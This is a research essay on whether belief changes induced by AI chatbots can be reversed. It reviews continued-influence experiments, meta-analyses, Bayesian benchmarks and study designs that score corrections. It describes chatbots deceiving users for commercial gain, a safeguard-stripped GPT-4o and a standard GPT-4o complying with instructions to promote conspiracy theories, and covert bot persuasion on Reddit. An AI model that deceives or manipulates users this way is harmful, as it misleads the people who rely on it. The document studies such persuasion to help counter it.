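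People evidently use a discredited claim to draw new conclusions even after they have read the correction. Earlier researchers had suggested that the claim's influence persists because people draw many conclusions from it before they learn that it is false, and cannot find and revise all of them afterwards. If that were the whole explanation, an immediate correction should have left less influence than a delayed one. But immediate corrections did not leave less influence, a result that Johnson and Seifert (1994) also report from two experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*.

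Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested whether just hearing about paint and gas was enough to cause this. In a new version of the story, a shop across the street sold these materials and the warehouse closet was empty. Students who read it gave an average of only 1.13 answers about the materials, although 80% of them could say what the shop sold. The average was 3.40 for students who read that the materials were in the closet and then read a correction, and 3.88 for those who read no correction. The claim affected people's inferences much more when it could explain the fire than when it was only a background detail.

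In a second experiment, with 81 students, some read a correction followed by evidence of arson, including petrol-soaked rags. Students who read only the correction gave an average of 4.14 answers that blamed the paint and gas, barely fewer than the 4.32 among those who read no correction. Adding the evidence of arson reduced this to 2.60, close to the 2.10 among students who had read only about arson. But students who read both the correction and the arson evidence still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times in the arson-only group.

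The influence researchers find also depends on how they ask about a belief. In the first of these two experiments, 64.5% of all the students, including those who had read no correction, referred to the materials as if they had been there, but only 13.1% blamed them when asked directly what caused the fire. Most chatbot experiments ask participants to rate the false claim itself, so they may miss this kind of influence. Ruth might rate the claim about monthly breaks at 20 again and still assume, when she gets a headache, that she has been taking her tablets for too long.

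### Why withdrawn information keeps its influence

Readers in the warehouse experiments seem to fall back on the paint and gas because an empty closet leaves the explosions and toxic fumes unexplained. If so, a retraction should work better when it comes with another explanation, and better still when that explanation covers everything the old one did. Suppose Ruth believed the chatbot because it explained why she was tired. A notice that its advice was wrong would leave her tiredness unexplained, and she might give up the belief more readily if her pharmacist found another cause.

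People may also store both a claim and its correction in memory but later think only of the claim. If this is the cause, the claim's influence should grow as memory of the correction fades and shrink when people see a reminder just before they answer. The high rates of recall in the warehouse experiments don't rule this out, because the students answered the questions about corrections at the end of the questionnaire. A student who remembered the correction then might not have thought of it when she explained the explosions a page earlier. Asking about corrections first would be a simple test.

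If people instead keep a belief because of reasons they came up with themselves, reminding them of the retraction should do little. The firefighter students had the retraction fresh in their minds but considered it irrelevant, because they now had their own arguments. The belief should also persist more the more someone has explained or defended it, which is what Anderson and colleagues found when they asked for a written explanation. This could matter for chatbots, which can easily ask a user to explain in her own words why a claim makes sense.

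Feelings can also outlast the belief that caused them. The political scientist Emily Thorson calls these lingering feelings "belief echoes". In her experiments, people read a damaging false claim about a political candidate, followed by a correction. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. If feelings are responsible, ratings of the facts should recover while ratings of the person or thing do not. Ruth might feel uneasy at the counter long after she had stopped believing the chatbot's claim that her pharmacist earned a commission on every packet.

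### How large the effect is

Across many experiments, the average influence that remains after a correction is much smaller than the warehouse fire experiment suggests. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the remaining correlation was only −0.05. This is about 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25. The p-value was 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that the average effect differs from zero is not strong.

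This average probably combines very different results for different kinds of correction. Simply stating that a closet was empty left nearly all of the influence in place, while a correction with a good alternative explanation removed most of it.

Averages can easily mislead, as a recent dispute about scientific misinformation shows. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, and concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Their corrected estimate was a standardised effect of 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues object that this figure combines two different quantities.

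The correction effect compares people who were misled and then corrected with people who were only misled, to measure how much the correction achieved. The persistence effect compares the corrected group with people who were never misled, to measure how much of the misinformation's influence remains. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a negative sign and averaged them with the correction effects.

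Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a diet. If someone wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, they are still five pounds short of their goal, but it would be a mistake to average the success and the shortfall and conclude that the diet had no effect. When he separated the two kinds of result, he found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39, which means that corrections changed people's beliefs but did not remove all of the misinformation's influence.

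Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never claimed corrections have no effect. Their own estimate of the correction effect is 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They combined the correction effect with persistence partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. They also did so because experiments with ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the literature on correction, and experiments with little persistence from the literature on persistence.

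Both estimates are therefore probably too high, and we can't tell by how much from adding them together. Simmons advises against citing even his own separate averages, because the underlying studies differ so much and some may be unsound. Few experiments measured both effects, which is the more serious limitation here. To calculate what share of a change a correction removed, a researcher needs three groups from the same experiment: people who were never misled, people who were misled but not corrected, and people who were misled and then corrected.

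### What an ideal reasoner would do

So far, the standard for a successful retraction has been that the belief returns to where it started. Anderson and colleagues argue that when all the evidence for a change of belief proves worthless, most people would agree that the belief ought to return to its original state. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, makes this idea exact.

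The arithmetic is simplest in log odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If we treat Ruth's ratings as probabilities, she began at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4 and log odds of −1.39. The chatbot moved her to 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2 and log odds of 0.41. Its message therefore added 1.79 to her log odds, which is a likelihood ratio of 6, so she treated the message as six times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

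Now suppose she learns that the chatbot would have told her the same thing in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the message should not have changed her belief. A full retraction should therefore subtract the 1.79 that the message added and bring her back to 20%. If she had meanwhile heard other evidence that doubled the odds, she should end at odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, because the retraction gives her no reason to discard that evidence.

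This calculation assumes that Ruth is certain of the retraction. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the notice is right, her probability should be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. A rating of 45% would be reasonable only if she thought the notice had a 37.5% chance of being right. Researchers can therefore ask people how much they trust a retraction and compare their remaining belief with what that level of trust would justify.

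The economists Duarte Gonçalves, Jonathan Libgober and Jack Willis tested the benchmark with coloured balls, a subject to which people bring no loyalties or childhood memories. In a simple version of the task, a box contains two yellow balls, two blue balls and a fifth that is equally likely to be either colour. Participants judge the colour of the fifth ball. Someone draws a ball at random, shows its colour and puts it back.

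A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the fifth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so it raises the odds that the fifth ball is yellow from 1 to 1.5. The odds should return to exactly 1 if a second draw is blue, which multiplies them by 2/3, or if the researcher reveals that the first draw was one of the four ordinary balls and so carried no information. Gonçalves and colleagues found that people did not fully unlearn the retracted information, and that they adjusted less to a retraction than to an equivalent new draw.

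This result is useful because most explanations from the warehouse experiments cannot account for it. Retracting evidence about a coloured ball leaves no gap in a story, the ball arouses little feeling, and a participant has no reason to construct a theory about it. Retractions may instead be hard to reason about. A new draw is evidence about the box, whereas a retraction is information about earlier evidence, and the participant has to work out what she would have thought without that evidence.

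The AGM theory of rational belief gives a different answer about where a person should end up. It is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. It describes a person's beliefs as a set of statements she accepts, with no degrees of confidence. She can revise the set by accepting a new statement and dropping whatever contradicts it, or contract it by giving up a statement without accepting anything in its place.

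Suppose Ruth firmly believes that her body will not get used to her tablets. The chatbot persuades her that it will, so she must give up her original belief to stay consistent. Then she reads the notice and gives up the new belief too. Contraction can only remove beliefs, so it cannot restore the one she started with. Ruth has followed the rules perfectly, but she now has no view on whether her body will get used to the tablets.

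The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about what Ruth remembers. In the Bayesian theory, she still has all the evidence behind her original 20% and only has to remove one item. In the AGM theory, she has only her current set of beliefs, with no record of what she used to think or why. Real people are probably somewhere in between. Ruth may remember that she once thought otherwise but have forgotten her reasons, and would then have to look them up or hear them from her pharmacist.

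A rating of 50 on a 0–100 scale is hard to interpret because someone with no view may well choose it. If Ruth goes from 20 to 60 and then to 50 after a retraction, she may still be influenced by a claim she says she has rejected. Or she may have rejected it completely but lost her earlier view as well. An "I don't know" option would help distinguish these cases. A rebuttal would also help, since someone with no view has nothing to defend and should accept good evidence easily.

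### Removing false memories

*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) reports that people can give up false memories of their own childhood, although these might seem harder to retract than a story about a warehouse. The participants' parents helped prepare plausible but invented events, such as getting lost or having an accident, and interviewers asked the participants about them in three sessions. With some participants, the interviewers only built rapport and explained that the events came from the parents. With others, they also used guided imagery, praised any details the participants offered and urged them to try harder to remember.

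*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27% of the first group and 56% of the second had a false memory by the end of the third interview. The interviewers then reminded participants that apparent memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explained that people reconstruct the past when they remember it. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, which Oeberst and colleagues say were the levels at the first interview. At a follow-up a year later, after a full debriefing, the rate was 5%.

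The procedure had less effect on memories of real events. This check matters because a method that made people doubt all their memories would also reduce false ones. A similar check would be useful for retractions of chatbot claims, since a warning that lowers belief in everything the chatbot said would look successful if researchers asked only about the false statements.

The evidence is less encouraging about belief than about memory. Greene and colleagues distinguish remembering an event from accepting that it happened. Immediately after the procedure, about 60% of the participants who had received the stronger suggestions still accepted the invented event. A year later, about 25% still accepted or remembered it. Some may have trusted their parents more than a general lesson about memory. Others may have been right, because the researchers had chosen plausible events and a parent could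 have forgotten a time when the child really did get lost.

People can also keep a vivid memory of an event after they stop believing it happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. He later learned that she had made up the story, and he stopped believing it, but the image stayed with him. Greene and colleagues suggest that some of the false memories that seem to survive a debriefing may be like Piaget's. They consider these less worrying because there is strong evidence that people act on what they believe about an event rather than on how clearly they can picture it.

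Before the full debriefing, Oeberst and colleagues reversed many of the memories by explaining how such memories arise. The process debriefing about the suicide notes had also worked by explaining how false impressions persist. Both cases suggest that people can sometimes correct a belief better when they understand how they came to hold it than when they are only told that it is false.

### Which beliefs a retraction removes

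A retraction works best on a new belief that depends on a single source. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found that corrections had a much larger effect on misinformation that researchers had made up (a correlation of 0.48) than on misinformation from the real world (0.14). People may have met the real claims many times and built other beliefs on them, so they would have more to revise than someone who first heard of a made-up warehouse fire ten minutes ago.

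The correlation also varied by subject, from 0.27 for health to 0.18 for marketing and 0.15 for politics. Ruth's belief about her tablets falls under both health and marketing, because the chatbot was trying to sell her a herbal remedy. The belief is also new to her and comes from one conversation, so it should be easier to remove than these real-world averages suggest. A political opinion that someone has held for twenty years will be much harder to correct after a chatbot strengthens it, and a retraction can at most remove what the chatbot added.

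False details in someone's memory of an event are often easy to correct. Greene and colleagues cite several experiments in which a debriefing undid false eyewitness memories and belief in fake news. A witness who learns that a researcher misled her about the colour of a car can change that detail and leave the rest of her account alone. A claim that explains several other things is harder to remove, unless the correction offers another explanation. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.55 for corrections that appealed to coherence, the highest for any type of correction they report.

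Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had heard the misinformation several times, when it came from a credible source, or when some time had passed before the correction. All three conditions could apply to a chatbot that a user trusts and consults every day. If the company that runs it discovers an error after a month, the user may by then have read the same mistaken advice in a dozen conversations.

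Corrections were more effective when they came from the source of the misinformation, possibly because people rarely admit a mistake without cause, which makes an admission convincing. This suggests that a correction from the chatbot would work better than one from a fact-checker, although all three sources of correction worked about equally well in the experiment with the friendly chatbot Drew. The advantage could also disappear if the user learns that the chatbot lied to her, because she would then have less reason to believe its correction than she had to believe its original claim.

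## How a reversal test is designed and scored

A reversal test measures how much of a chatbot's influence a correction removes and how much remains. It needs at least three ratings from each participant and, ideally, four groups of participants. The design is much the same whether the correction is a retraction or a rebuttal, but each needs its own comparison group.

### Four ratings and four groups

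Suppose researchers want to know how well people recover after an AI model argues that microwaving vegetables destroys most of their vitamins. The claim is false, but many people are unsure about it, and participants rate it 50 out of 100 on average before the conversation (b0). After ten minutes with the model, the average is 64 (b1). The participants then read a rebuttal that explains how different cooking methods affect vitamins, and the average returns to 50 (b2). Another rating some weeks later (b3) would show whether it stays there.

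The recovered share is the part of the induced change that the rebuttal removes:

recovered share = (b1 − b2) / (b1 − b0)

In this case the formula gives (64 − 50) / (64 − 50), or 100%, which suggests that the rebuttal completely undid the effect of the conversation. But a good rebuttal would also lower the ratings of people who had never heard the model's arguments, and the formula leaves out this effect. To account for it, researchers can randomly assign participants to four groups, two of which talk to the model about something unrelated.

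| Group | Conversation | Text afterwards | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Unrelated | Unrelated | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuaded only | Microwaves | Unrelated | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| Rebuttal only | Unrelated | Rebuttal | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Persuaded, then rebuttal | Microwaves | Rebuttal | 50 | 64 | 50 |

People who read only the rebuttal end at 38. Those who talked to the model before reading it end at 50, where they began. The residual influence of the conversation is the difference between these two groups, 50 − 38, or 12 points. Among people who read no rebuttal, the conversation made a difference of 14 points, so the rebuttal removed only 2 points of the conversation's effect. The persuaded participants' final rating is close to the 52 that Bayes' rule predicts for someone who treats the model's arguments and the rebuttal as independent evidence and keeps both.

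A bare retraction withdraws the claim without giving evidence about vitamins, so the natural comparison is the untreated group. If the persuaded participants read only the retraction and ended at 57, their recovered share would be 50% and their residual influence would be 7 points, the difference between 57 and the untreated group's 50.

Comparing a retraction with an untreated group assumes that the retraction has no effect on people who never heard the claim. It might have one, since a reader who is told that a footballer's absence was not due to a failed drug test may think of drugs for the first time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented news reports in which the claim and the correction were each either present or absent. Corrections on their own did not make readers rely more on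 the false claim, either immediately or a week later. The evidence was mixed when the researchers chose stories that would make readers sceptical of the correction. An untreated group is therefore a reasonable comparison for a retraction that people trust, and researchers who doubt that people will trust their retraction can add a group that sees only the retraction.

In the first two of these experiments, every participant experienced all four conditions with different stories. Comparing each participant with herself reduces the number of people needed, but it would work less well with chatbots, because someone who has just learned that the first conversation misled her will not approach the second in the same way.

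Researchers need the persuaded-only group as well as b1 because its second rating shows how far the belief falls without a correction. If that group's rating fell from 64 to 60 while participants read an unrelated text, 4 of the 14 recovered points would not be due to the rebuttal. The group matters even more for b3, because a corrected belief may rise or fall as people forget what they read, and researchers can interpret that change only by comparing all the groups after the same delay.

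The recovered share is unreliable when persuasion has barely changed a belief. A participant who goes from 50 to 51 and then to 49 has a recovered share of 200%, and for one who stays at 50 the formula divides by zero. Researchers should therefore calculate it from group averages. The share can also be negative, if a rebuttal strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes some participants who became more committed to a policy position after a chatbot gave them factual information framed around opposing values, but it also cites large replications in which factual corrections rarely backfired.

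Showing that a rebuttal has removed all the influence takes far more participants than showing that it has removed some. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and each group contains 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around a residual influence of 12 points runs from about 5 to 19. Researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to measure the residual influence to within 2 points. In smaller studies, finding "no significant difference" from the rebuttal-only group is weak evidence of full recovery.

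### The people behind the average

In a second invented experiment, 100 people again start at an average of 50, rise to 64, and return to 50 after the rebuttal, but 90 of them end at 46 and the other 10 at 86. The recovered share is still 100%. If the rebuttal-only group also averaged 50, the residual influence would be zero, even though one person in ten was left nearly convinced of something false.

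Researchers can find such a group by looking at the whole distribution of ratings. A few people would probably rate the claim above 80 whatever anyone told them, so researchers also need to compare the count with that of a group that saw only the rebuttal. If 10% of the persuaded participants end above 80 after the rebuttal and 2% of the rebuttal-only group do, the conversation probably accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points, although researchers can't tell which participants make up that difference. Averages would be especially misleading for a model that affected only a few of its users.

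Two similar average changes in belief can come from very different individual changes. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a model raised belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for them, about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. But belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, while it rose that much in only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Small changes were more common when the model argued for a theory.

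Ratings taken before and after a conversation also don't show when the belief moved. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a proposition after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. A typical proposition was that social media are making people stupid, and most conversations lasted four turns. The researchers sorted 84 of these belief traces into two clusters. In one, with 44 people, belief hardly changed. In the other, with 40 people, belief moved a long way early on and then partly moved back, leaving an average change of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the end.

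If belief often peaks early and then slips back, b1 depends on when the researcher stops the conversation, and a correction given just after the peak will be credited with a decline that had already begun. Including a persuaded-only group protects against this mistake. The two clusters are less certain, because the sorting method can divide people into groups even when they vary smoothly, and Moore and colleagues say the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall. They also warn that repeated questions may change behaviour, for instance by encouraging people to settle on a stable answer. Researchers could check this by questioning a random half of the participants only at the beginning and the end.

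The same tracing during a correction could show whether a belief falls as soon as a person learns that the chatbot misled her, or only when she hears the evidence against the claim. Costello and colleagues gave people a written disclosure followed by a corrective conversation and asked for one new rating after both, so their data cannot separate the two effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a procedure that comes closer to separating them. Its participants learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive in a partial debriefing, judged its advice again, and received the full debriefing only at the end.

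### Ways of undoing the change

A bare retraction is the best way to test whether a belief still depends on the claim that produced it, because any fall in the rating must come from the withdrawal itself or from what people infer from it. The test fails if participants do not take in the retraction. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79.1% of people who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent later recalled it correctly, and 1.4% of a group that saw no disclosure recalled seeing one.

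Dropping everyone who forgot the notice would bias the comparison, because the people who remember it are probably more attentive in other ways. The researchers in that study instead used random assignment to estimate the effect on those who recalled the disclosure. If a retraction notice lowered the average rating by 8 points and raised the share of people who recalled one by 77.7 percentage points, the same method would put its effect on those people at 8 / 0.777, or about 10 points. This estimate is valid only if the notice had no effect on people who couldn't recall it, which is doubtful because someone may have read it, revised her belief and then forgotten why.

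Using a rebuttal lets researchers answer the more practical question of whether good evidence will bring people back to a reasonable view. But a fall in the rating is then weak evidence that the original claim has stopped influencing them, so a rebuttal-only group is essential. Costello and colleagues had neither a rebuttal-only group nor an untreated one. They left out a group without a persuasive conversation because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else, but that finding doesn't show how far the corrective conversation would have moved someone who had never been misled.

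Many political questions involve no false claim to retract, so researchers can use an opposing case of equal strength instead. They would first find two sets of arguments that move new participants equally far from 50 in opposite directions, say by 14 points. One group then hears the case in favour followed by the case against, and another group hears them in the opposite order. If order makes no difference, both groups should finish near 50. If the first group finishes at 57 and the second at 43, each has stayed closer to the side it heard first, and the second case has not fully undone the effect of the first.

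A model given the same instructions for both sides can still make a stronger case for one of them. Costello and colleagues wrote matching instructions for and against each conspiracy theory. In an experiment where the model also had to argue truthfully, it raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against one, because there were more true arguments against the theories. Researchers therefore have to measure the strength of each case on people outside the main test.

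In all these versions, somebody gives participants the correction. A test can instead give them only the means to check, as Ruth had with her leaflet. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) recommends measuring whether users verify, defer to or critically evaluate what a model tells them, including through their behaviour. A record of what participants looked up would distinguish someone who never checked from someone who read a reliable source and kept the belief anyway. Only the second person's belief resembles lock-in, but the first case may be much more common outside the laboratory.

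### Other reasons why a rating might move

A correction makes it fairly obvious which answer the researcher wants. A participant who has just confirmed that she understands the chatbot misled her may lower her rating out of politeness, or to avoid looking foolish. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments rarely adjust their answers to suit the researcher. They add that a wish to please should have affected what people said they would post online as much as what they said they believed, but the chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories changed stated beliefs far more than stated intentions to post. This is a reasonable defence of the persuasion results, but a weaker one of the correction results, because the correction states much more openly what participants ought to think.

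An experiment in *Just the Facts* tests more directly whether people changed their ratings to please the researcher. If they did, belief should have fallen further among participants told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. It fell by 9.1 points in that group, compared with 10.9 among participants who were not told. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points.

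Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to report what they believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's prediction, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers based the payment on either the first or the revised estimate, chosen at random, from one randomly chosen round, so participants had a reason to take both estimates seriously. This method requires a question with a known answer, so it would suit the claim about vitamins but not a question about immigration policy.

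Selecting people for their extreme ratings creates another problem. Some of them will have given an unusually high answer by chance, and their next answer will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* studied people who had rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or more. In its second experiment, ratings fell by 1.4 points among those who then discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, and by 14.6 points among those who discussed the conspiracy theory, so regression explains little of the larger drop.

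A reversal test can have the same problem at b1. Suppose researchers correct only the participants whose ratings rose by at least 20 points. Some of these people will have moved the slider too far and will seem to recover when they use it more carefully next time. Researchers can account for this by giving the correction to a randomly chosen half of the selected participants and comparing the two halves.

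Participants who leave before the end can also distort the result. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of the main conversation group dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message and 2.4% of the control group. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed their mind, the estimated effect was still 12.5 points. A cautious test of correction should instead count people who leave after b1 as still holding the belief at full strength, because those annoyed by the correction may be the most likely to quit. Wardle and colleagues quote participants from an earlier conspiracy experiment who were plainly angry at having to argue with a machine.

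They also object that a chatbot is an unusual kind of treatment, because its replies are unscripted and depend on what each participant writes. In that earlier experiment, one short prompt led to about 1.4 million words of chatbot text. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate of the average effect of talking to a particular model with particular instructions, but not of the effect of any one argument the model used. When the correction is also a conversation, both halves of the test vary from person to person, so researchers should at least publish the prompts, the model versions and the transcripts.

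The corrector may also be much better at correcting beliefs than anyone the participant would ordinarily meet. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI corrector had both the persuader's instructions and the transcript, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that current models already out-persuade experts. The form of the correction also matters. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a conversation with an AI reduced belief in new conspiracy theories about two attacks on American political figures more than a fact sheet did. *Just the Facts* suggests that much of this advantage comes from tailoring, because a single AI message written for the individual believer kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

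Recovery after a tailored AI rebuttal is close to the most that ordinary corrections can achieve. Researchers could estimate recovery after other corrections by randomly assigning people to different sources, such as a one-line notice, a fact sheet, a human adviser or an AI that has not seen the transcript.

### Questions that catch what a rating misses

The warehouse experiments showed that people may reject a claim when asked about it directly and still use it to explain something else. A test therefore needs some questions that never mention the claim. Prike and colleagues asked readers what would make a good headline for a news report, how such a situation could be avoided and what should happen next. If asked how a school could improve its lunches, someone who still half believes the story about microwaves might suggest that the kitchen stop using microwaves.

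Open questions like these take a lot of work to score and are tiring to answer online. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the warehouse experiment on the internet with six such questions. They gave an answer one point if it stated or strongly implied that the paint and gas had contributed to the fire, and two trained coders agreed on 88% of the answers. Multiple-choice questions would be quicker, but one of the options has to repeat the false claim, and repetition can make a claim seem truer.

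Scoring rules can affect the result of a reversal test. In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, an answer to one open question counted as showing no reliance on misinformation if the participant mentioned the retraction, even if she also mentioned the original claim. That is sensible when someone writes that an emergency landing was first blamed on the weather and later on a mechanical fault. But people in the warehouse experiments remembered the correction and still relied on the claim, so the rule could miss some of the influence the question was meant to detect. The study also used six rating scales, which reduces this risk.

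A reversal test needs a separate measure of feelings. *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of false information about a person's character, included an 11-item scale of how likeable the person seemed, along with statements such as that he should be ashamed of his behaviour. Researchers could ask Ruth similar questions about her pharmacist.

### When behaviour and belief come apart

Even a careful measure of belief may predict behaviour poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group who discussed a neutral topic.

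The researchers then compared conditions and found no significant correlation between the AI's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

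These correlations are across conditions, so they do not show that a person who changes her mind is no more likely to act. Among individuals in the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, changes in belief correlated with changes in willingness to share posts (0.41 and 0.34). The condition-level estimates are also imprecise. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and the eight strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that a real relationship would have been hard to detect. However, the same data showed a very strong link (0.87 in the first experiment) between how much participants said they had learned and how far attitudes moved, but no such link for signing.

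A bigger difficulty for reversal tests comes from another finding, that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support a petition, whereas signing increased mostly among those who already did. An existing supporter might rate her support the same before and after the conversation but sign only because of it. Her b1 would equal b0, so the test would have no induced belief to reverse, even though the conversation changed what she did.

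Tests should therefore let people reverse a choice as well as a rating. In the first petition experiment, participants had raised money for the organisation behind the petition and could redirect it to another charity at the end of the survey. Participants the AI had persuaded were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar measure, in which participants could keep a product they had selected or take a payment instead. People a chatbot had actively persuaded valued their selections at least as much as people who had chosen without such persuasion.

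Neither study corrected the persuasion before offering the choice. Researchers could test whether the change in behaviour survives correction by first revealing the chatbot's aim or rebutting its claims, then measuring what share of people still keep the product. Because keeping it means giving up money, politeness would influence their choice less. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the actions they studied required little of participants, and that the results may not extend to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

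### The cases that researchers cannot test

Researchers who deliberately mislead people must plan the correction before they know whether it will work, so in practice they can induce only changes they expect to reverse. Costello and colleagues warned participants on the consent form that the information might be inaccurate, and those who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing to finish the study. They accepted only people who had rated a theory between 25 and 75, which excluded committed believers. For ethical reasons, they also asked for mock social media posts instead of real ones.

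These precautions are right, but they limit what the results can show. The experiments most relevant to lock-in would use months of conversation with a trusted companion, people in a mental health crisis, or a model instructed to make its claims resistant to correction. No ethics committee should approve such an experiment if researchers have good reason to think the resulting beliefs would survive a debriefing. Published tests will therefore disproportionately involve beliefs that looked easy to undo, and even if all of those beliefs were reversed, that would be weak evidence that others could be.

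The delayed rating has the same problem. To measure b3 cleanly, researchers must leave a persuaded-only group misinformed for weeks, during which its members may act on the false claim or repeat it to others. This is easier to do with a contested political opinion or an invented news story than with a claim about blood pressure tablets. Wardle and colleagues doubt that even an immediate debriefing is always enough, because most debriefing guidance assumes a single static message, such as one fabricated post, rather than a conversation that adapts to the person and may reinforce a belief over several turns. They hold that participants should leave a study no worse off, in their beliefs or psychologically.

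Some researchers have evaded such limits. Wardle and colleagues describe an experiment in which chatbots tried to persuade members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview without their permission and against the forum's rules. This approach is unethical. It is also badly suited to a reversal test, because researchers need to get several ratings from the same people and make sure they receive the correction.

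Simulated participants would avoid the harm, but they are only useful if they change their minds as people do. Moore and colleagues found that language models playing participants were too easy to persuade. One simulated rating moved by 0.89 on a 0-to-1 scale when the persuader only repeated that a proposition was false. A second kind of simulator, which keeps a record of related beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message, was less swayed by repetition alone, and an AI judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones. But these checks concerned persuasion, and a simulator that passes them could still respond to a retraction quite differently from a person.

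## Experiments that corrected beliefs induced by AI

The four experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to a reversal test of AI persuasion. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers later corrected the people the model had misled, which let them compare the same belief before the conversation, after it and after the correction.

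### How the correction worked

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards. After the second rating, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory saw a screen explaining that the AI might have given them false or misleading information. They answered questions to show they understood this, then began a second conversation in which a model corrected what the AI had said in the first.

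The researchers told the correcting model that the participant had heard false claims from a "misaligned AI". They instructed it to acknowledge this without judgement, identify the false claims, correct each one with detailed, verifiable facts, and offer some critical thinking tools for the future. Its first message had to address every incorrect point. Participants could send up to ten replies or leave after one, and they rated the theory for the third time immediately afterwards.

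In this experiment, the same modified version of GPT-4o that had misled participants also corrected the false claims. This required changing the model's instructions but not restoring its safeguards.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o. The model's safeguards made little difference, as it tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The table gives the average changes in belief, in points on the 0–100 scale.

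| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After arguments for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction that followed | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final rating compared with first rating | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After arguments against the theory, with no earlier persuasion | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third, probably because the researchers estimated the changes separately.)

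Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction "more than undid" the effect of the persuasion. The recovered share of the induced change, calculated with the simple formula, was 141% in the first experiment and 129% in the second.

### Below the starting point, but above the debunked group

The correction might also have lowered the ratings of people who had never been misled, so a recovered share above 100% doesn't necessarily mean complete success. The last row of the table suggests how large this effect could be. In the first experiment, participants who heard only arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting point, while those who were first persuaded and then corrected finished 5.8 points below theirs, a gap of 6.3 points. The gap was 9.7 points in the second experiment.

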